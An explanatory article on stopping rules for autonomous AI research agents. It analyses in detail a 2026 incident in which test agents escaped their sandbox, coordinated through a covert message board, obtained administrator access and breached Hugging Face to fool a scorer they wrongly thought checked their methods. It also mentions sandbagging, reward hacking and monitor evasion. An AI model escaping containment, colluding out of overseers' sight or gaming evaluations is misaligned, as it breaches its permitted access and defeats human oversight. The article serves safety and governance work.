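# Stopping rules for autonomous research agents that meet dangerous or unexpected capabilities

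## What a stopping rule for a research agent contains

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments, code or analyses over many steps with little human direction. A run is one continuous piece of that work, such as a training job, an evaluation or an experiment. A stopping rule, written before the run begins, sets out which observation ends or suspends the run, who acts on it, and what must be true before work resumes. AI companies and laboratories need such rules because agents now work for hours without supervision, many at a time. A run can also produce something nobody planned for, such as a sudden new ability, an action outside the computer system meant to contain the agent, or a result that would be dangerous if misused.

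### The working day of a research agent

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers use agents mostly for routine work, such as writing research or infrastructure code, watching training jobs and fixing whatever breaks. Some researchers run four or more agents at once, including the subagents that their agents launch. High-level planning remains a tiny share of what the agents write, and people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, so fewer colleagues now see strange errors.

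In the natural sciences, Kosmos, a commercial system that reads literature and analyses data, takes up to 12 hours to complete a research cycle. On average, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers before it delivers a report. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, object that a scientist cannot steer it during a cycle. Other systems control physical equipment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them back to Adam, a robot that chose and performed experiments on yeast genes, then used the results to revise the probabilities of its hypotheses. A stopping rule for such a machine has to cover the laboratory equipment as well as the code.

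It is hard to tell how much research companies now delegate to AI, though two of them have published numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee it. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that in August Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, collaborated with people on more than 90%, and worked fully autonomously on none of it. "Led" means that the model does most of the task while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. The share Claude led was below 1% in February.

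To produce the 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude analyzed how people and AI did those tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because Claude models graded Claude's own share of the work, the figure is better for tracking a trend than for establishing how large that share is.

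OpenAI instead compares agent-workdays with human workdays. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures running time, so it does not mean that each researcher has gained the output of three more. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in November agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

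The number of agents matters more for stopping than any of these percentages. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, too many for human supervisors to watch them all.

### The five parts

A stopping rule needs a trigger, an observer, an action, a person with authority and a condition for resuming. Under a complete rule, for example, the network monitor might suspend a run if the agent tries to reach any address outside the approved list. The safety engineer on call would then decide within the hour whether to end the run, and nobody could resume it until an engineer had explained the attempt and closed the route.

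The trigger is the observation that activates the rule. It may be a test score that passes a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a halt become mandatory. It may be a boundary violation, an attempted or successful step outside the agent's permitted access. The boundary is usually a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach or change. Or it may be a hazardous finding, a research result that could cause serious harm if somebody used or spread it, whatever the agent intended. A person or a program must be able to observe the trigger, so it has to be an event like "the agent requests a password it has no permission to use" rather than "the agent becomes dangerous."

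The observer is the person or program that watches the agents. At the scale of 30,000 agents, it is nearly always software. Anthropic's system screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system examines finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, IT之家 reports, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, so for the rest the rule depends on how well the program sorts them. One common automated method is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads a model's written reasoning and its actions to find dangerous or unauthorised behaviour.

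The rule then specifies the action to take and who can order a stronger one or call it off. It should give this authority to a role that is staffed at all hours, and the person in that role should not need the consent of whoever is waiting for the result. It also makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it, since a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

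People writing a stopping rule can easily leave out the condition for resuming because they are focused on the emergency. Without that condition, a pause lasts until someone becomes impatient and restarts the work.

### From refusing a step to pausing a programme

Any stopping rule can halt or pause a run when nothing dangerous is happening (a false stop) or let a run continue when somebody should have halted it (a missed stop). The milder the action, the more false stops an organisation can tolerate, which is the main reason to have several actions available.

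| Action | What happens | Cost of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a step | The agent itself decides not to start or continue part of the task | One piece of unfinished work |
| Pause | The run is on hold and can resume from the same state | Idle machines |
| Escalate | The decision passes to a person or team with more authority | Staff time, often at a bad hour |
| Halt the run | The agent, an automated system or a person ends it | The run, or whatever nobody saved |
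| Halt all similar runs | Every run with the same model, tools or environment ends | The work of several teams |
| Pause the programme | A whole line of development is on hold | Weeks of progress, perhaps a lead over competitors |

Escalation doesn't quite fit this ladder, because it changes who decides without stopping the agent. If an organisation escalates without pausing the agent, the agent keeps working while the human reads, and it works much faster than the human does. For anything that might be irreversible, the organisation should pause the agent before escalating.

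Halting all similar runs is much more disruptive than halting one. The argument for doing so is that agents with the same model and tools probably share the same fault. If one of them has found a gap in the sandbox, the others have access to the same gap.

OpenAI reached the bottom row in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment after the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening behaviour that earns reward.) A lack of evidence that systems are safe could also trigger a pause at this level, even without an incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that companies may have to slow down once they can no longer confidently show that their systems are safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*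 (2026).

### Where the rule sits

Some stopping rules are built into the agent, as instructions or as habits from training. Their great advantage is that the agent is present at every step and often has the best view of what it is doing. They fail when the agent misreads the situation, or when training has taught it to finish no matter what. Reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and an agent rewarded only for completed tasks has had little practice in leaving one incomplete. One remedy is a safe exit, which lets the agent end a task without penalty when it cannot complete it properly.

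Other rules are enforced by the system that runs the agent, through its sandbox, network filter, monitor, and a counter that ends a job after a set number of steps. These work whether or not the agent cooperates, but they catch only what their engineers thought to look for. A filter can block a download from an unknown site, but it can't detect hazardous content in a legitimate output file.

The third place is the organisation's policy, which lists thresholds, names the people in charge and requires them to act. Policies fail for familiar human reasons, such as when the person on call is asleep, when the text covers only training and the problem arises in an evaluation, or when staff ignore an alarm that looks minor because a deadline is close.

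Each of the three can fail while the others work as designed. An agent might correctly end its own run, but the scheduling software then restarts the unfinished job. The filter might block and log an attempt, but the policy assigns nobody to read the log. A manager might order a halt, as the policy requires, but the stop command reaches only the main agent and leaves its subagents running. These failures are the reason to have a rule in all three places, though this reasoning holds only while the three stay separate. If an agent can edit the settings of its own monitor, a failure in the agent soon becomes a failure in the monitor.

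### Ordinary stopping

Research often stops for reasons unrelated to danger, such as someone answering the question or the money running out. Builders of AI-scientist systems have thought carefully about this kind of stopping.

Deep Research, the system that Weidener and colleagues built for biology, works in cycles of planning, carrying out tasks and reflecting on the results. In its autonomous mode it stops after 20 cycles by default. It stops earlier if the planning component proposes no next step, which the designers treat as a sign that the research has reached its objective. In the semi-autonomous mode the default limit is five cycles, and after each one a "continue research" component chooses between going on and waiting for the user. Seven situations make it wait:

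- findings that contradict each other on the central hypothesis
- an ambiguous request
- possible next steps that lead in incompatible directions
- a hypothesis that has become stable and well supported
- a question that already has a sufficient answer
- evidence that supports rival conclusions
- a large analysis that the user did not explicitly request

None of the seven is about danger. The last comes closest, since it covers an agent going beyond its brief, but its examples are heavy computations such as training a model or analysing a whole genome. The autonomous mode has no human checkpoints.

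In Deep Research, the surrounding system enforces the cap on cycles by counting them, but the AI judges whether the work has converged. That judgement can be wrong. On BixBench, a test of computational biology, the system's data-analysis component answered 48.8% of the open questions correctly. A budget is also a weak limit when runs are cheap. Sakana's AI Scientist, an earlier system, goes from idea to finished manuscript without human intervention for about $15 a paper.

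More caps and better convergence tests would not turn ordinary stopping rules into a safety measure, because ordinary rules end runs that have gone stale, while a safety rule may have to interrupt a very productive one. Deep Research, for example, continues by itself when the path ahead is clear and each cycle adds enough new information. A run that has just found a dangerous ability may easily meet both conditions.

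### One night's run

Suppose a chemistry group leaves an agent working overnight on a model that predicts how compounds behave in the body. The agent has a budget of 12 hours, and its sandbox allows downloads only from a short list of sites. At 23:40 the model's score on a held-out test rises from 61 to 88 after a change that should hardly have mattered. At 01:15 the agent tries to download a file from a site not on the list, and the filter blocks it. By 03:50 the output folder contains an unrequested ranking of compounds that the model rates as extremely toxic to people. The agent records good progress and starts the next experiment.

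The trigger first needs a definition of "unexplained". The leap could come from test answers that leaked into the training data, from reward hacking or from a real advance, and the rule has to take effect before anyone knows which. The group must also decide in advance whether a failed download attempt counts if the sandbox held, and whether an attempt counts for more when it follows a strange score. The ranking crosses no numerical limit and breaks no permission, so only a description of hazardous content written beforehand would catch it.

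The evaluation software records the score and the filter records the download, but neither checks the output folder. If that is left to the researcher who arrives at nine, the ranking stays there unreviewed for five hours, during which the agent can build on it.

The actions also differ. The score warrants at least a pause that preserves the exact state, so that somebody can repeat the test. The download is already blocked, so the remaining questions are whether this run may continue and whether other groups are using the same agent and tools tonight. Pausing the run leaves the ranking readable to everyone with access to the folder, so the action has to cover the file too.

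Deciding who has authority is difficult here because the head of the group understands the chemistry but badly wants the result, while the engineer on call can judge the download but knows nothing about toxicity. The rule has to specify who decides each question and whose decision stands if they disagree.

Before work resumes, a person should confirm the score on a test the agent has never accessed and find out why the agent sought the file. The ranking is harder to deal with, because a pause preserves the state of the run, which now includes the ranking. The group must either remove every trace of it from the agent's working material or discard the night's work and start again.

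## The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, reached the public internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had already seen agents exceed their permitted access three times, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, the company could have stopped the work, but the work either continued or resumed within days.

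Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its public products. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could all install software from the same internal package server. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, drove most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part.

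### Late May: a team sees the message board

The first signs appeared during ordinary training rather than in a hacking test. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May, some agents had also gained internet access that their tasks did not allow. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the disallowed access.

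Somebody at OpenAI knew about the unauthorised communication and internet access six weeks before the intrusion. But OpenAI seems to have had no rule that made either observation a reason to stop a run or tell someone senior. Its plan after the incident includes writing such a rule, which will cover attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

A pause in May would have delayed research but no product, because the training runs were for research models that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Continuing did more harm than it appeared to, because training kept shaping the models. Training of a new "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison drew from an August talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. The model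 that led the intrusion learned while the board and the route to the internet were both open. OpenAI later reviewed one of its training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on.

### 27 June: the on-call staff let the run continue

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found its agents using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also features this decision prominently.

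The responders probably did not know about the administrator access, since OpenAI says it found evidence of it only on 5 July. But they knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them.

Here the trigger and the observer both worked, but the rule set no action in advance, so the outcome depended on the judgement of whoever was on call that Saturday. The rule may also have left unclear who had authority, since OpenAI's word "advised" doesn't establish who decided. The company has since said that it will clarify who can pause or end activity in such cases.

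Halting would have meant losing one evaluation run, which OpenAI could have repeated. A pause would have been less disruptive and given somebody time to read the messages. Instead, the agents kept their administrator access for eight more days. Late on 4 July, their activity overloaded the package server and took it out of service, and OpenAI then had to interrupt its evaluations anyway.

### 5 to 7 July: the repair and the restart

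An alert on 5 July led responders to the compromised server. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator access. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw the same day. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed, which would have looked like confirmation that the fix worked to anyone who saw them.

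The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its significance. According to WIRED, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". But the team in May had seen the board, and the responders on 27 June had named it in connection with an alert. When WIRED asked why nobody passed this on, a spokesperson said only that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

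This time the problem was the condition for resuming the evaluations. OpenAI required the server to be repaired, and it was. But OpenAI did not require an explanation of why the agents had broken into the server, or evidence that they would now behave differently. Those requirements would have further delayed tests that help OpenAI choose safeguards before a release, but they would not have interrupted any runs, because the evaluations had already stopped.

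OpenAI could also have restarted on a small scale. Instead, researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets for several days of work (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A trial with a few hundred agents might have revealed the problem at lower risk, but only if someone had been reading what the agents did. The first runs in the investigation's data began around 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again just after midnight.

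### 8 to 19 July: no observer

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and it shared them. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Within 13 hours the agents went from running code on one part of those systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

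Nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening, so nobody decided to let it continue. The company already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

Two events slowed the attack, and neither is known to have resulted from a stopping rule at OpenAI. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but guess that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

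Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, while ExploitGym was still running, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity finally led OpenAI back to the evaluation. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read hundreds of stored secrets. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, when it began its wider containment.

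An observer for these evaluations would have needed computing power, staff attention and possibly time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion to ask for better monitoring, worried that nobody was properly watching the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. The report relies on emails that the newspaper saw and on workers it does not name, and it doesn't link the warning to any particular alert. It does suggest that managers would have judged a halt by the days lost before a release. A junior responder would find that kind of delay much harder to impose than the loss of one run.

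### A security fault or agent behaviour

OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was sensible for a security fault. When an outsider breaks in, the defenders find the route, close it, change the credentials and rebuild what the intruder touched, so that the intruder has to start again from outside.

In July the intruder was OpenAI's own workload, which the company was about to run again. The new runs gave the same kind of agents the same tasks and the same reasons to look for a way around the sandbox. Closing one route did not remove those reasons, and the agents found another through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same software.

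The security label also determined which experts examined the evidence. A security engineer who finds an unauthorised administrator account asks how somebody created it. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, would also ask what the agent was trying to achieve, whether training had rewarded it, and whether other runs showed the same behaviour. The messages would have helped answer those questions, but rebuilding the server wiped the live board as a side effect. OpenAI had preserved the old storage, but the people running the response did not know it contained conversations.

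The label persisted after the discovery. OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, described a "security incident during model evaluation" (OpenAI, 2026). By late August, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that responding to it takes specialists from several teams. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company still treats the problem as mostly prosaic. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI's postmortem spends pages on what training had taught the models, but it fairly describes the decision to restart.

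### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents did. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in and a few declined.

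Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted them on the first night.

The investigators' evidence improved greatly between visits. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. During the second visit, they traced a random sample of board messages back to the agents that wrote them and discovered that most of the attack was missing from their data. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. When the investigators repeated the exercise with 100 messages, they found the exact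 action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, so the figures for the board are fairly reliable.

The interpretation is less reliable. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

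The limits on scope matter more for the question of stopping. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in May and the alert of 19 July. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July fell within those dates, but the parties agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. No outside investigator has therefore checked who knew what at the time OpenAI let the evaluation continue, or when it later restarted it. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account and on journalists for that information.

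OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures as trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues say they flagged every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

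The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and to have experiments that remove parts of that data to see which parts produce the behaviour. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) went beyond voluntary access and called for mandatory independent audits. The letter also cited safety researchers who had warned that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched six days earlier, could make this kind of investigation harder.

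### An outlier or a general problem

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that persist for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its data partly support this explanation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

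But each ingredient is common in research. OpenAI deliberately trained for persistence and collaboration, and it concedes that it can't ensure every task is solvable as intended when training on this scale. It had also left out of the evaluation the safeguards that worked so well in the experiments. And the behaviour began before the ingredients came together in July. Mowshowitz stresses in *What Happened* that the board first appeared among models in training, where no hacking test could explain it. Several OpenAI researchers told the METR team that the models involved had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May.

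The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that models from Meta and Anthropic also broke into real companies during tests. The same contractor had mistakenly left internet access open in those tests, so the agents did not have to escape. The incidents are therefore better evidence of careless test environments than of a shared tendency among models to escape.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, so their report can't settle that question. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, expressing a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", which fits poorly with the description "outlier".

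"Outlier" reasonably describes the extent of the attack, which took tens of thousands of simultaneous agents, a shared server and budgets that lasted for days, but the warnings came from smaller and more ordinary versions of the same conduct. A stopping rule written for the full combination would not have applied until about 8 July, whereas one written for unauthorised communication or internet access would have applied in May.

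### What hindsight makes too easy

Nobody received the warnings in sequence, though they look unmistakable when read that way. In the first message on the board, an agent asked for a missing file. The agents posted such notes with credentials OpenAI had issued them, and the company trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, so an observer could have taken the board for clumsy teamwork.

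The alert of 27 June was ambiguous for a different reason. ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, so an engineer on call would expect suspicious traffic from it. The traffic's destination was unexpected, though, because the agents were exploring OpenAI's own network rather than the targets in their tasks. The outage of 4 July was ambiguous too, since it looked at first like an overloaded server.

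The disallowed internet access in May and the compromise that responders found on 5 July were much clearer signals. OpenAI's rules on access varied by workload, so someone might have needed a quick check to confirm that the May access broke them. Responders did treat the July compromise as serious.

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. An alert also has to lead to a halt, and the alert on 27 June did not.

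OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ on whether the company should have responded sooner. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary says that they "should have". Deciding between the two would require knowing how many other alerts reached the on-call staff in May and June and turned out to be harmless. If there were only a few, stopping the run on 27 June was the obvious choice, but if there were hundreds, a rule strict enough to stop it would also have stopped much harmless work.

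## Capability thresholds as grounds for stopping

Each warning that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion was something an agent had already done. A capability threshold can trigger a stop earlier, because it depends on what tests show a model could do, even if the model has never tried. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of such thresholds, and these frameworks contain their most serious promises to stop work.

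### Turning an ability into a trigger

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, places one threshold at the point where a model gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological weapon than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI can't let people try to make such a weapon, so it has to choose a safe substitute test and decide which score counts as crossing the threshold.

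OpenAI assesses in two stages whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have the capability. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed the actual threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so a high score starts a review but does not by itself stop anything.

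Holden Karnofsky had described a similar arrangement a few months earlier in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). A tripwire is an ability that a developer agrees in advance to treat as a reason to stop unless certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", a demanding test so close to the real danger that a model which fails it very probably lacks the ability. For biology, that might mean watching novices attempt a harmless laboratory task for months with the model's help. No company can repeat such a trial for every new version, so it runs quicker tests often and reserves the limit eval for models that do well on them. This works only if the quicker tests are easier to pass than the limit eval, because otherwise a model that could pass the limit eval might fail the quicker tests and never be given it.

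Tests can also miss some of what a model can do. OpenAI tries to get as much from a model as a determined attacker could, by using its highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, but it still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy changelog that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the resulting risk was small. The problem is probably worse for research agents, which may have days to work and can pool their discoveries, as they did in the July intrusion. A test of one agent working alone would miss any capability that agents gain by pooling discoveries.

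A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, the company should either find a way of testing that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound for the true score. The first option has become harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. The tests don't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but they do make a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A sensible precaution is to compare test scores with the agent's everyday work, and to treat an agent that does better at work than in the test as if it had reached the trigger.

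### What the three frameworks require

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
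|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without people | Lower: significantly helps people with basic training make weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Upper: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
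| Cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so without people across many hardened critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack from a goal alone | No threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Speeds up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or replaces any AI research team at a similar cost |
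| Does crossing require a halt? | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Not automatically. Some delays depend on what competitors do | The company may put development on hold |

Of the three, only OpenAI has an unconditional halt, and it covers all three kinds of ability. At the High level, the company can continue development under suitable security controls but must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate clause requires those safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues. OpenAI writes the standard itself, so the halt lasts as long as the company takes to write and meet it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. It tightened its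 controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet comply.

Anthropic's delay clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, which its policy defines as those that cross the threshold for AI research. A model could cross both biological thresholds without activating any of the clauses. Even for a highly capable model, the clauses apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell, so in most situations the clauses leave the decision to its judgement. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the clauses do not cover.

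Capability thresholds can be vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objects that the High cyber level is unclear and requires automation, although AI might give human attackers an enormous boost long before it automates their work. The objection is fair, since two engineers could easily disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened". The critique also considered the Critical level extremely high, but Astra reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the definition. Developers therefore need a finished plan even for thresholds that look remote.

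Vague thresholds are most harmful when the evidence is mixed, and a rule can limit the harm by specifying in advance how to treat uncertainty. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which the company treated its inability to rule out the Critical level as sufficient reason to act. In February 2026, Anthropic found that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It nevertheless determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had already promised to do for its stronger models. For a research run, being unable to rule out that a threshold has been crossed is a good reason to pause, but not to discard the work.

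### How the halt clauses changed

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed further development only if a model's risk was no worse than "high" after safeguards. Under the 2025 version, whether development must halt depends on the model's capabilities and on whether OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

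Google DeepMind also softened its language. In 2024 it said it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready. In the 2025 text, a response plan "may" include such a hold.

Anthropic changed its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, turned most of the demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to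 pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. It says that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. In announcing the new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) presents the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now requires public risk reports every three to six months. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company used one of these reports, a 186-page document, in August to argue that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards described there.

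Critics answered that the old promise had been valuable because it was unconditional. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change to a conditional policy "massive" and said the earlier text had plainly been presented as unconditional. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless.

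The timing supports the critics. Anthropic reported on 10 February that it had difficulty ruling out the AI research threshold, and it replaced the policy on 24 February. That doesn't prove that the difficulty led to the new policy, and a rewrite of this size must have taken longer than two weeks. OpenAI had said in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. But Astra arrived before the update, and OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of it dated from 2023. Companies have the strongest reason to revise a threshold when a model is about to cross it, which is also when they know most about it.

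No document that a company writes for itself can fully solve this problem, but a stopping rule for a single run can avoid the worst version of it. The organisation can apply threshold changes only to runs that start after the change, and require approval from someone outside the team waiting for the result.

### Acceleration as a trigger

The threshold for AI research differs from the other two because crossing it shortens the time available to respond to everything else. It is also the hardest to define. Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

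Under the July text, one way to cross the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. The doubling must plausibly come from automation, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. "Double" means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, their combined effect is ninefold, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not count unless progress itself doubled.

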